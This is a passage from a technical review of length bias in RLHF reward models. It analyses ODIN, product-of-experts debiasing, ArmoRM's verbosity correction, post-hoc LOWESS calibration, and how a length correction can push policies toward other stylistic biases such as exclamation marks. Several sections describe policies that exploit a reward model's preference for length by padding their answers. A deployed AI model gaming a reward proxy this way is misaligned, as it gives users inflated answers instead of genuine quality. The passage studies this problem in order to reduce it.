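| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy, chosen response longer | 86.8% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy, chosen response shorter | 39.3% | 44.8% | 45.4% |

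The length loss accounted for nearly all of the reduction in the correlations between score and length. Adding the orthogonality loss moved Pearson's coefficient from −0.05 to −0.03 and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. The researchers give no error bars, and differences this small could be due to variation between training runs. In the baseline row, Kendall's coefficient is unexpectedly higher than Spearman's. If scores and lengths were roughly normal with a Pearson correlation of 0.451, Kendall's would be about 0.30 and Spearman's about 0.43, so the published columns may be swapped. Both coefficients fall to almost zero whether or not they are.

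The loss of accuracy is small, and it does not show that the model became a worse judge of quality. The labels favor long responses, so a model that stops using length should agree with them somewhat less often. *ODIN* claims in the abstract of its February 2024 preprint that the method "almost eliminates" the correlation between reward and length, but the conference version from later that year omits "almost".

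### The preference for longer responses does not

The accuracies in the last two rows of the table changed far less than the correlations. ODIN with both losses is right on 82.4% of the pairs in which annotators chose the longer response and on 45.4% of those in which they chose the shorter one, and the latter is still below chance. The gap is 37.0 points, down from 47.5 for the ordinary reward model.

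These figures also show how often each model gives the longer response the higher score. The longer response was the annotators' choice in 66% of pairs, so ODIN prefers it in

$$0.66 \times 0.824 + 0.34 \times (1 - 0.454) = 0.73$$

of all pairs, if ties are rare. The same sum gives 78% for the ordinary reward model. Both models, then, choose the longer response more often than the annotators did.

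The 73% share compares responses to the same prompt, while the published Kendall correlation of 0.008 pools responses to different prompts. Among pairs of responses to the same prompt, Kendall's coefficient is 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46 under ODIN, against 0.56 under the ordinary model. ODIN therefore reduced the correlation with length by about 98% on the pooled measure and about 18% on the within-prompt measure.

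The training objective makes such a result easy to reach. Adding a term that depends only on the prompt to the quality score can change the length loss but not the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose the quality score still contains a length bias $\beta L$, and half the variance in length lies between prompts. If the network subtracts $2\beta$ times the average response length for each prompt, the bias no longer contributes to the pooled correlation. The Bradley–Terry loss stays the same because the subtraction is the same for every response to a prompt. The network could learn to do this because it receives the prompt as input and can roughly estimate the length of a typical response. The ODIN paper doesn't give a within-prompt correlation, so we don't know whether its network did this. *Reward Bias Substitution* documents the same split between pooled and within-prompt figures for a different method,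 which corrects scores after training.

Not all 37 points should be read as length bias, though, because label noise also widens the gap. Suppose the longer response is truly better in 80% of pairs, annotators mislabel 24% of pairs at random, and a reward model with no length bias picks the truly better response 88% of the time, whether it is the longer or the shorter one. Annotators would choose the longer response in 66% of pairs, and the model would match their choice on 82.4% of those pairs and 45.6% of the others, almost exactly ODIN's figures. Most of the labels favouring the shorter response would be mistakes in this scenario, so the model would usually be right when it didn't match them.

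At the other extreme, if all the labels were correct and the two kinds of pair were equally hard, the whole gap would come from length bias. The published accuracies fit both extremes. They limit how large the remaining bias can be, as long as the other causes also widen the gap, but they don't show that any remains. Assuming 24% noise and no bias is generous, so length bias probably explains part of the gap. Matched pairs like those in RM-Bench could narrow the range.

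The gap was 10.5 points smaller for ODIN than for the ordinary model. Label noise cannot explain this difference, because both models were tested on the same pairs with the same labels. ODIN's accuracy was 6.1 points higher on the pairs where the shorter response won and 4.4 points lower on the others. The second group is nearly twice as large, so overall accuracy was slightly lower.

### What the policies did

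A reward model matters mainly for the policy it trains, so the ODIN researchers used theirs to train policies, with 7,494 prompts and two reinforcement-learning algorithms. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) limits how far a single update can change the probability of a response. ReMax is simpler and compares the reward for each sampled response with the reward for the response the policy produces by always picking the most likely next token. For the win scores, GPT-4 compared each pair of responses in both orders, because language-model judges tend to favour one position.

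The researchers tuned PPO extensively for the ordinary reward model, searching over the learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty, the limit on each update, the number of responses sampled per round and a cap on the reward. The values they list make 324 combinations, though they did not finish all the runs with the weakest KL penalty. They also ran PPO with an explicit length penalty. Several of these settings helped a little. A stronger KL penalty, for example, kept responses short, but it also kept the policy close to Vicuna-7B and lowered its win score. The researchers could not find a simple rule for tuning the settings together.

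Even so, ODIN's Pareto front was higher with both algorithms wherever responses averaged at least 210 tokens. This result is more convincing because the baseline had more runs, which should have favoured the ordinary reward model. The researchers discount responses shorter than 210 tokens because Vicuna-7B averages 220 and anything much shorter may be poor. A developer who wants terse answers would care most about those shorter responses.

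The policies' responses also got longer. The researchers selected ODIN policies with average response lengths of 230, 245 and 260 tokens for closer testing, and the longest average is 18% above the starting model's. Under the covariance formula in the first section, light training on a reward that is uncorrelated with length within each prompt would not change average length. The growth therefore fits the 73% figure better than the near-zero pooled correlations. It is only supporting evidence, because heavier training can lengthen responses in other ways. It also doesn't show that the extra text was padding, since better answers may need more words.

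Eight college students compared ODIN's policies with policies trained on the ordinary reward model plus a length penalty, whose responses were of similar length. Each student judged 90 samples. The students preferred ODIN's policy in all five comparisons, by the widest margin at 260 tokens. They had instructions to value brevity, but this should not have favoured either side much because the lengths were similar. The study was small and used the same set of prompts as the GPT-4 ratings.

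Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Vicuna-7B scored 32.68, the 230-token ODIN policy 34.64 and the ordinary policy of the same length 33.90. *ODIN* claims that its policies did better at every length, but at 260 tokens the ordinary policy was slightly ahead on two of the four benchmarks. Differences of less than a point are weak evidence either way. The benchmarks do show that removing the length head did no visible damage to general ability.

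### A plain length penalty as the alternative

The obvious cheaper remedy is to leave the reward model alone and charge the policy for each token during reinforcement learning:

$$\hat{r}_{\text{penalised}}(x,y) = \hat{r}(x,y) - \alpha L(y)$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the ordinary reward, including the KL penalty. The researchers tried six values of $\alpha$ with ReMax, from one millionth to one thousandth of a reward point per token, and four with PPO. The length penalty raised the Pareto front for both algorithms. ODIN raised it further, even though the length penalty had more points with the same other settings.

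In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a request to prove that 3 + 5 = 9. The ODIN policy answered in 18 tokens that the claim is incorrect and the sum is 8. The PPO policy with a length penalty used 69 tokens to give the same correction, repeat it as a basic fact, and offer further help. The example is hand-picked, but it shows the kind of padding at issue.

It is not obvious why ODIN should do better than a length penalty. In the worked example, a penalty of $0.5L$ turns the biased reward $Q + 0.5L$ into $Q$, and a penalty of $L$ turns it into $Q - 0.5L$, which is what ODIN's quality head would learn. If the bias were the same straight line for every prompt, a penalty with a well-chosen $\alpha$ would do as well as a second head. The researchers explain that a penalty can remove only a linear link, whereas ODIN's rank correlations also vanished. But ODIN's loss uses Pearson's coefficient,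 which measures only a linear link, so training does not force a curved one to disappear.

Another possible explanation is that the length bias differs between prompts. A penalty subtracts the same amount per token for a recipe as for a yes-or-no question, while ODIN's heads take the prompt as input and can treat the two differently. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. In practice, finding a good $\alpha$ for the penalty requires repeating reinforcement learning with different values, and one PPO run took about 11 hours on eight A100 processors. ODIN adds no settings to that stage, and its own two settings can stay at 1.

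### Two models instead of two heads

The idea of training a part to absorb the bias and then discarding it is older than ODIN. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used two complete models, a main expert of 7 billion parameters and a bias-only expert of 560 million. A product of experts multiplies their outputs, which is the same as adding their logarithms:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log r_\phi(x,y) + \log r_\psi(x,y)\big)$$

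The main expert $r_\phi$ and the bias-only expert $r_\psi$ train together on the preference pairs, but only the main expert supplies rewards for PPO.

No term in this loss refers to length, so Shen and colleagues handicapped the small bias-only expert to make it learn length. They gave it a higher learning rate, on the theory that small models with large steps pick up coarse patterns first, and added random noise to its input so that the meaning would be hard to recover while the length stayed visible. These handicaps don't guarantee that it learns only length. In a test of different sizes, the bias-only expert's accuracy rose from 56.4% at 560 million parameters to 66.7% at 7.1 billion. A model that used length alone would not be expected to improve with size, so the larger versions must have learned something about content as well, which weakens the training pressure on the main expert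 to learn it.

Shen and colleagues' method reduced the correlation between reward and length much less than ODIN did. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, the Pearson coefficient fell from 0.393 to 0.299 for a reward model built on BLOOMZ, from 0.277 to 0.221 for one built on Meta's first LLaMA, and from 0.177 to 0.149 for one built on Alpaca, a fine-tuned LLaMA. Shen and colleagues say the method reduces length bias but may not eliminate it.

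The effect on the policy could still be considerable. PPO made Alpaca's responses 34% longer with the ordinary reward model and 14% longer with the product of experts. Length growth therefore fell by 59%, while the pooled correlation fell by 16%. Human judges preferred the product-of-experts policy's responses to the ordinary policy's, with a score of 57.5% when a tie counts as half a win. ODIN's policies still produced longer responses after the pooled correlation had nearly disappeared. The two studies used different models and data, so this is not a controlled comparison, but they give little reason to expect the pooled correlation to predict what a policy will do.

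### Later variants

ODIN's length head learns a straight line, and real length bias can rise and then level off. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* replaces the length head with a separate model that learns to predict the reward from length, whatever the shape of the curve. If $\hat{r}$ is its prediction, the reward model then minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \big|\rho(r, \hat{r})\big| + \mathcal{L}_{BT}$$

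where $\mathcal{L}_{BT}$ is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The two models take turns, eight training steps each, so if the reward model develops a new kind of dependence on length, the fitting model can learn it in its next turn. With a flexible enough fitting model, a correlation of zero would mean that the average reward is the same at every length, a stronger condition than ODIN's. It still says nothing about responses to a single prompt unless the correlation is a within-prompt one.

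*CoLD* (2025) applies the idea to process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. A bias estimator trains alongside the reward model with the loss $-\lambda_b\,\rho_b^2$, where $\rho_b$ is the correlation between the estimator's output and step length, while the reward model is trained towards a low correlation with length. Another loss trains the combined score to predict whether the step is correct. The estimator's loss differs slightly from ODIN's because it squares the correlation. A strong negative correlation therefore lowers the loss as much as an equally strong positive one, so the estimator can also absorb a preference for short steps.

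## What does subtracting the length component from a score achieve?

ODIN separates length from quality during reward model training. A developer can also start from existing scores, estimate how much of each one is associated with length, and subtract that amount. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, does this to its attribute scores before combining them. Post-hoc reward calibration, also from 2024, does it to the single score of an already trained reward model. Both methods can reduce the measured correlation with length to about zero, but the scores alone aren't enough to determine how much of that correlation was bias.

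### ArmoRM's nineteen scores

In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started from a Bradley–Terry reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 8B. They froze the network and replaced its reward head with a linear layer with nineteen outputs, one for each kind of rating in eight datasets. Five outputs predict HelpSteer's ratings, including verbosity, and five predict UltraFeedback's. Others cover safety and the style and readability of code. Because the network was frozen, training the new layer was ordinary linear regression, which they ran on a CPU. Most responses have ratings from only one dataset, so the squared-error loss skips missing ratings.

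Most of the nineteen scores turned out to correlate strongly with verbosity. ArmoRM therefore adjusts each score $r_i$:

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

The coefficient $\lambda_i$ is the value that makes $r'_i$ uncorrelated with $r_{\text{verbose}}$ across the responses in UltraFeedback. UltraFeedback has no verbosity ratings, so $r_{\text{verbose}}$ is the model's prediction, which it learned to make from HelpSteer.

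A small neural network called the gate then combines the adjusted scores. It takes only the prompt as input and assigns each attribute a non-negative weight $g_i(x)$, with the weights summing to 1. The gate can put most of the weight on safety for a prompt that could draw an unsafe answer, and on helpfulness for a mathematics question. It is trained on preference pairs from ten datasets with the Bradley–Terry loss, while the parts of the model below it stay fixed.

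The correction has to come before the gate, because a gate without negative weights cannot penalise anything. If all nineteen scores rise with verbosity, any fixed weighted average of them rises too. Writing out the final score shows what the correction adds:

$$R = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r'_i = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i - \Big(\sum_i g_i(x)\,\lambda_i\Big)\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

The last term lets verbosity have a negative net weight. In an example from Wang and colleagues' model card, the prompt asks for synonyms of "beautiful" and verbosity has a net weight of −0.109. Code complexity has the largest weight, 0.199, which is odd for a vocabulary question and a reason not to read the weights too literally as explanations. The verbosity prediction is also only an estimate. The model predicted 1.3 for the example response, while HelpSteer's annotators gave it 2 out of 4.

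### Choosing the coefficient

For Pearson's correlation, $\lambda_i$ has an exact formula. The correlation is zero when the covariance is zero, and covariance is linear:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verbose}},\; r_{\text{verbose}}) = \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbose}}) - \lambda_i\,\mathrm{Var}(r_{\text{verbose}}) = 0$$

$$\lambda_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_{\text{verbose}})}{\mathrm{Var}(r_{\text{verbose}})} = \rho\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}(r_i)}{\mathrm{sd}(r_{\text{verbose}})}$$

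This is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the attribute score from the verbosity score. Apart from a constant, $r'_i$ is the vertical distance from that line.

If a helpfulness score has a standard deviation of 10, a verbosity score has a standard deviation of 8, and the two correlate at 0.6, then $\lambda = 0.6 \times 10/8 = 0.75$. The subtraction therefore lowers the helpfulness score by 0.75 points for each point of verbosity.

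| | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Corrected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 80 | 90 | 80 − 67.5 = 12.5 |
| Response B | 72 | 60 | 72 − 45 = 27 |

A leads by 8 points before the correction and trails by 14.5 after it. The two would tie at $\lambda = 8/30$, or about 0.27. The new ranking is therefore right if and only if more than about a third of the 0.75 is bias.

ArmoRM uses Spearman's correlation, which has no such formula. It depends on the order of the corrected scores, so as $\lambda$ grows, the coefficient jumps only when two responses swap places. Each swap puts a less verbose response above a more verbose one, so every jump is downwards, and bisection will find where the coefficient crosses zero. The coefficient may jump over zero, but with UltraFeedback's quarter of a million responses, its remaining distance from zero is negligible.

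The correlation with verbosity is guaranteed to be zero only on the data used to set $\lambda$. If the two scores in the example each kept the same spread on another set of prompts but correlated at 0.2, a coefficient of 0.25 would be enough. Using 0.75 would leave a correlation of −0.38 with verbosity, so the corrected score would favour terse answers. The correction also targets rated verbosity, which is different from length. A long answer to a question that needs one can have a low verbosity rating, and ArmoRM's correction would barely change its score.

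### How gating can restore the correlation

Even on the reference data, nineteen uncorrelated scores do not guarantee an uncorrelated total, because the gate changes their weights from prompt to prompt. Fixed weights would give that guarantee for Pearson's coefficient, since the covariance of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances. But ArmoRM uses Spearman's coefficient, which doesn't add up in this way, so its scores would lack the guarantee even with fixed weights.

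In the following example there are two prompts, each with a terse and a wordy response, and two corrected scores.

| | Verbosity | Score A | Score B | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, terse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt 1, wordy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Prompt 2, terse | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt 2, wordy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Score A is higher for the wordy response on the first prompt and for the terse response on the second, so it has no correlation with verbosity over the four responses. Score B does the reverse and is also uncorrelated. But a gate that uses A for the first prompt and B for the second produces a score identical to verbosity. If the gate instead puts a weight of 0.9 on the selected score and 0.1 on the other, terse responses get 0.1 and wordy ones get 0.9, so the correlation is still 1.

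Training can push the gate toward such combinations because it uses preference pairs, and in most such datasets the chosen responses tend to be longer. Whether this happened in ArmoRM is unknown. Checking would require measuring how the final score $R$ correlates with verbosity and with length within prompts, but Wang and colleagues report only benchmark accuracy.

### What ArmoRM's benchmark result shows

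RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The most interesting comparison is between ArmoRM and the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its frozen network.

| RewardBench category | Bradley–Terry model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Prior sets (half weight) | 74.9 | 74.3 |
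| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

Some of ArmoRM's improvement over the Bradley–Terry model is what a penalty on verbosity would produce. Huang and colleagues, who developed post-hoc calibration, point out that always picking the shorter response is right on 90% of Chat Hard. ArmoRM gained 11.7 points there and lost 2.5 on the ordinary Chat category. But it gained almost as much on reasoning, where it may have helped that its gate had trained on 80,000 pairs from a dataset of mathematical solutions. ArmoRM also differs from the Bradley–Terry model in its attribute ratings, gate and extra preference data, and neither the paper nor its appendix reports a test without the verbosity correction. That test would require only setting every $\lambda_i$ to zero and retraining the gate, which takes a single graphics processor.

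A later examination of the model's internals doesn't fill the gap. Nadaf (2026) used *reward-lens*, a software library for studying reward models, to compare ArmoRM's scores for longer and shorter answers. The difference was −0.02 standard deviations, against −1.13 for a Skywork reward model, but the test used only three pairs of responses. Nadaf also shifted the models' internal activations along directions for six concepts. ArmoRM's reward fell slightly along the verbosity direction and rose along the other five, as expected if the correction works. However, the library by default treats ArmoRM's reward as the plain average of its nineteen attribute directions, which bypasses the gate and may also bypass the correction.

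### Correcting a finished reward model

Post-hoc calibration needs less than ArmoRM does. Huang and colleagues use only a batch of responses, their lengths in characters and the scores a reward model has already given them. The reward model needs no retraining or new labels, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one CPU. They treat each score as an underlying reward plus a bias that depends only on length. They then estimate the typical score for a response of a given length and subtract it.

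The simplest version averages the scores of all responses within some distance of that length. This works badly where responses are sparse or the bias changes quickly, so the main version uses LOWESS, a standard smoothing technique that fits a separate straight line around each point:

1. For response $i$, take the fraction $f$ of responses that are closest to it in length, and let $D_i$ be the distance to the farthest of them.
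2. Give each of these responses $j$, at distance $d_{ij}$, the weight $\big(1 - (d_{ij}/D_i)^3\big)^3$, which falls from 1 for a response of the same length to 0 at the edge.
3. Fit a weighted straight line of score against length, and read off its value $\hat r(|y_i|)$ at the response's own length.
4. Reduce the weight of responses that lie far from the fitted curve, so that outliers matter less, and repeat the fit. Three rounds are the usual number.
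5. Subtract the fitted value, so that the corrected score is $r(x_i, y_i) - \hat r(|y_i|)$.

A corrected score of 0.4 means that a response scored 0.4 points above what is typical for its length. The curve of typical scores can bend, so the correction per added character can vary. Say the typical score is 1.0 at 500 characters, 2.2 at 1,500 and 2.5 at 3,000. A 1,500-character response that scores 2.3 then has a corrected score of 0.1, and a 500-character response that scores 1.4 ranks above it with 0.4. Between 1,500 and 3,000 characters, where the curve is nearly flat, the correction shifts the comparison by only 0.3 points. ODIN also tests a length penalty that subtracts a fixed amount per character, which can't vary in this way.

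The method acts on the final score, so no later gate can undo it. But like ArmoRM, it relies on pooled data. In the second section's example with two prompts, the longer response scored 2 points higher on each prompt, but the average score across both prompts was the same at every length. A curve fitted to those scores would be flat, so the correction would not change them.

### RewardBench favours shorter answers

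Huang and colleagues applied the method to 33 Bradley–Terry reward models, using the models' published RewardBench scores. The average absolute Spearman correlation with length fell from 0.293 to 0.023, whereas a fixed length penalty only reduced it to 0.209. The correlation fell to near zero largely because the curve was fitted to the same 5,970 responses used to measure the correlation.

Accuracy is a better test, because the fit never uses the preference labels. The LOWESS correction alone raised the average RewardBench score by about 2.9 points. Applying a length penalty before LOWESS raised it by 3.11 points, which is the headline figure Huang and colleagues report. Almost all the models improved, and the worst loss was about 1 point. Models that had favoured long answers more strongly tended to gain more. The average gain was smaller, about 1.6 points, for 46 DPO-trained policies used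 as implicit reward models. The simple averaging version was also less reliable on these policies and cut one model's score from 71.5 to 49.9.

These gains are hard to interpret because the benchmark itself leans towards short answers. Always picking the shorter response is right on 60% of RewardBench, so any change that makes a reward model favour brevity will tend to raise its score, whether or not the model had a length bias. Huang and colleagues tested this by multiplying the subtraction by a constant $\gamma$:

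$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \gamma\,\hat r(|y|)$$

If the method's assumptions held on RewardBench, $\gamma = 1$ would give the highest average accuracy. The highest came at $\gamma = 1.4$, which overcorrects and makes the scores favor short answers. A preference for short answers may also explain the extra benefit from the length penalty. The RewardBench results therefore show that the correction moves many models' scores in a direction the benchmark rewards, but they can't show whether the correction is the right size.

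Huang and colleagues also tested the correction on AlpacaEval data, using reward models to rank 184 language models by their responses. Eight of the ten leading reward models showed a severe length bias, including FsfairX, which supplied ArmoRM's frozen network. After LOWESS, the rankings from these eight generally agreed better with people's votes on Chatbot Arena, with a rank correlation of up to 0.975. The corrected rankings usually matched a length-adjusted version of the Arena even more closely, as expected when both rankings have had a length effect removed.

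### Training policies on corrected scores

The corrected scores can also be used to train a policy. Huang and colleagues took about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with five responses to each from the starting model, and scored the responses with an existing reward model. They fitted the LOWESS curve to these scores and subtracted it. For each prompt, they paired the response with the highest corrected score, as the chosen one, with the response with the lowest, as the rejected one. They then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, so the correction affected training only by changing which responses were in the pairs.

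The experiments used two starting models, Llama 3 8B and Google's Gemma 2 9B, with two reward models, FsfairX and GRM. The table shows AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates.

| Policy and reward model | Win rate, raw scores | Win rate, corrected | Characters before DPO | Characters, raw scores | Characters, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, FsfairX | 41.82 | 51.37 | 1,967 | 2,404 | 1,867 |
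| Llama 3, GRM | 41.00 | 50.49 | 1,967 | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma 2, FsfairX | 62.79 | 69.54 | 1,521 | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma 2, GRM | 63.21 | 70.45 | 1,521 | 2,106 | 1,780 |

With the correction, the Llama policies' answers became about 5% shorter instead of longer. The Gemma policies' answers still grew by 17% to 18%, compared with 38% to 55% without the correction. As with ODIN, a pooled correlation near zero did not keep every policy's answers at their original length. Values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 mostly gave intermediate results, so a developer can choose a partial correction.

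A plain length penalty did nearly as well as LOWESS. It reached 48.41 for Llama 3 with GRM and 67.46 for Gemma 2 with FsfairX, about 2 points below LOWESS in each case. But LOWESS needs less tuning. In the AlpacaEval test, the same penalty per character was far too weak for some reward models because their scores were on a larger scale.

DPO also lowered the policies' average on eight standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, in one case from 63.69 to 55.28, and both corrections reduced the drop. This is useful evidence because most of these benchmarks don't depend on whether a judge prefers long or short answers. The win rates are less independent of the training method, because AlpacaEval's adjustment fits a length effect to the judge's preferences and removes it, much as the method does with the rewards. A mistake in that approach could therefore affect both the training and the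 test.

### When longer answers contain more

An answer can be longer because it contains more of what the reader needs. Subtracting the whole length component from its score removes the credit for that content along with the bias. If responses of length $L$ have an average quality of $q(L)$ and a bias of $b(L)$, their average score is $q(L) + b(L)$. The regression estimates this sum, and subtracting it leaves $r^* - q(L)$ instead of the underlying reward $r^*$.

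Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the expected difference in underlying reward between responses of any two given lengths is zero, which makes $q(L)$ constant. They consider this reasonable for a broad collection of prompts, but note that it fails for some subsets, such as prompts that all ask for concise answers.

The assumption is false in the running example, where quality $Q$ and length $L$ correlate at 0.5. The biased reward is $Q + 0.5L$, and its average at a given length is $L$, half from bias and half from real quality. Full subtraction leaves $Q - 0.5L$, the same reward as ODIN's quality head. In the second section's comparison, that reward gained slightly less quality than the biased one, though it prevented any growth in length. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 would leave exactly $Q$, but choosing that value requires knowing in advance that half of the slope is bias.

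The correction's limited effect partly answers this objection. It never changes the order of two responses of the same length, and a long response keeps all the credit for being better than other long responses. The long response loses only the credit for what long responses offer on average, so little information about quality is lost if most extra length is padding.

How much of the length component reflects padding has to be measured. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) split a response's quality into two parts. Desirability covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, estimated by its conditional entropy, and it usually grows with length. With GPT-4 as the judge, they changed one part at a time. Three copies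 of a response pasted together added no information, and their win rate against the original was below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost heavily. Detailed GPT-4 answers without such defects beat its ordinary answers, which beat its concise ones.

This evidence suggests that the judge wasn't simply favoring longer answers. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two parts, because repetition and irrelevance lower desirability as well as adding length, but it still casts doubt on the idea that true quality is independent of length. Hu and colleagues also scored GPT-4's answers with ten reward models, and every one scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest, averaging 4.09 and 1.16. They call this length bias, but by their own account the higher scores could partly reflect how much information the answers contain.

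Their human study provides a more direct check, but it tests AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, not a reward model. People compared three sets of GPT-4's answers with ordinary reference answers, and then with references of similar length that GPT-4 had written to a word limit. The third set of answers came from a prompt that asked for relevant, logical and detailed answers.

| Answers | Win rate with people, ordinary references | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate with people, references of similar length |
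|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.81 | 35.16 | 29.56 |
| Detailed | 61.61 | 54.13 | 56.02 |
| Relevant, logical and detailed | 66.70 | 49.37 | 58.88 |

Hu and colleagues compare the length-controlled rate with people's preferences on the ordinary references and conclude that it is badly misaligned. That comparison is a little unfair, since the adjusted rate is meant to predict preferences at equal length. Against the references of similar length, it is only 1.9 points too low for the detailed answers and 5.6 points too high for the concise ones. But it is 9.5 points too low for the relevant, logical and detailed answers. People still preferred those answers when the lengths were similar, while the regression showed no advantage for them. The answers were both better and longer, and the adjustment seems to have over-corrected by attributing the improvement to length. The references could account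 for some of the difference, because a word limit may have made them worse.

If the length-controlled rate somewhat favors concise answers, part of the 7 to 10 points that the corrected DPO policies gained may come from the measure. Their smaller fall on the standard benchmarks suggests that the measure doesn't account for all of the gain.

### Why the scores cannot settle the split

More data of the same kind would not show how much of the length effect is bias. For any function $h$ of length,

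$$r = r^* + b(|y|) = \big(r^* + h(|y|)\big) + \big(b(|y|) - h(|y|)\big)$$

so moving $h$ from the bias to the quality leaves every score as it was. The reward $Q + 0.5L$ could be quality $Q$ with a bias of $0.5L$. It could also be unbiased, if readers really value longer answers that much, or it could be a quality of $Q - 0.5L$ with a bias of $L$. Calibration always returns the last reading, because only there is quality uncorrelated with length. Ordinary preference labels don't help either, since a rater's choice reflects the sum.

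A well-known theorem describes a similar problem in a more general setting. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) studies methods that try to recover, without labels, the separate factors that make images vary, such as an object's shape and position. It proves that if the true factors are independent, infinitely many other sets of factors would produce exactly the same data, with every new factor depending on all the old ones. For example, if $a$ and $b$ are independent standard normal variables, so are $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. Changing $a$ alone changes both new variables, but the two pairs have the same distribution, so no amount of data can show which pair is the real one.

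Locatello and colleagues tested more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and training settings mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. Most of the methods removed correlations from the randomly sampled version of a representation but not from the average version, which people normally use. ArmoRM's gate creates a similar risk, because the correction makes the separate scores uncorrelated, but the policy trains on their combination.

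The theorem does not rule out separating length from quality. It concerns unobserved factors, but length can be measured by counting characters. It also assumes that the factors are independent, which length and quality probably are not. And Locatello and colleagues stress that separation can succeed if the method builds in assumptions that match the data. Calibration assumes that average quality is the same at every length, so the result depends on how well that assumption holds.

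A developer can replace the assumption with evidence from outside the scores. If an editor removes padding from a response and readers confirm that no content was lost, any drop in the score must come from length bias or from some other change in style. Adding relevant, checked facts to a response would similarly measure the legitimate part of the length effect. RM-Bench's rewritten answers are close to the padding pairs, but its concise versions are summaries, which may omit content. With enough pairs that differ only in padding, a developer could estimate the bias directly and choose $\gamma$ to match.

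## Does removing length bias leave other biases in place?

The corrections in the last two sections target length alone. Reward models can also favour bold text, enthusiastic openings or agreement with the user, and a length correction changes the pull of any such attribute that is correlated with length. Subtracting $\beta L$ from a reward $r$ changes its covariance with another attribute $F$ to

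$$\mathrm{Cov}(F,\; r - \beta L) = \mathrm{Cov}(F, r) - \beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F, L)$$

An attribute that tends to accompany length loses some of its pull, and one that is more common in short responses gains some.

The running example can show both effects. Its biased reward is $Q + 0.5L$, which a full length correction turns into $Q - 0.5L$. Suppose bold text correlates at 0.6 with length and 0.4 with quality, while exclamation marks correlate at −0.2 with length and 0.2 with quality. If the policy moves as far from the starting model as in the second section's comparison, the two attributes grow by these amounts, in standard deviations:

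| Reward | Bold text | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| $Q + 0.5L$ (biased towards length) | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| $Q - 0.5L$ (after the correction) | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Exclamation marks multiply after the length correction, even though neither reward contains a term for them, because the optimization that used to lengthen responses now increases whatever else distinguishes the high-scoring ones. *One Bias After Another* cites *Reward Bias Substitution* for the warning that corrections along a single axis tend to redirect a bias instead of removing it.

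### Other attributes after a length correction

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, trained policies with the DPO recipe that Huang and colleagues had used for post-hoc calibration, then counted style features in their answers to MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. The table shows Google's Gemma 2 9B after training with two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, and two length corrections, a fixed penalty per character and the local regression from the previous section. The last column divides the average number of bold markers by the average length.

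| Policy | Characters | Paragraph breaks | Exclamation marks | Bold markers | Bold markers per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 1,323 | 7.80 | 0.42 | 14.82 | 11.2 |
| GRM | 1,538 | 8.62 | 0.50 | 21.22 | 13.8 |
| GRM, length penalty | 1,194 | 7.64 | 0.66 | 18.30 | 15.3 |
| GRM, local regression | 1,446 | 8.40 | 0.62 | 19.98 | 13.8 |
| FsfairX | 1,612 | 7.85 | 0.24 | 18.64 | 11.6 |
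| FsfairX, length penalty | 1,346 | 6.65 | 0.24 | 15.25 | 11.3 |
| FsfairX, local regression | 1,289 | 6.20 | 0.20 | 14.20 | 11.0 |

With GRM, both corrections reduced paragraph breaks and bold text but increased the number of exclamation marks. Bold text fell partly because the answers were shorter, since its density under the length penalty rose from 13.8 to 15.3 markers per 1,000 characters. With FsfairX, none of the three untargeted features increased, and the density of bold text hardly changed. Whether a length correction makes another bias worse therefore depends on the reward model.

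The rise in exclamation marks calls for some caution. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations of two turns each, so an extra 0.16 marks per answer comes to about 26 marks in all, and a few effusive answers could account for them. The policy also used more exclamation marks even though the length penalty weakened GRM's preference for them in the training pairs. Among pairs where the two responses differed in exclamation marks, GRM chose the one with more in 67.6% of cases without the penalty and 59.0% with it.

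### Hiding an attribute from the score: DIR

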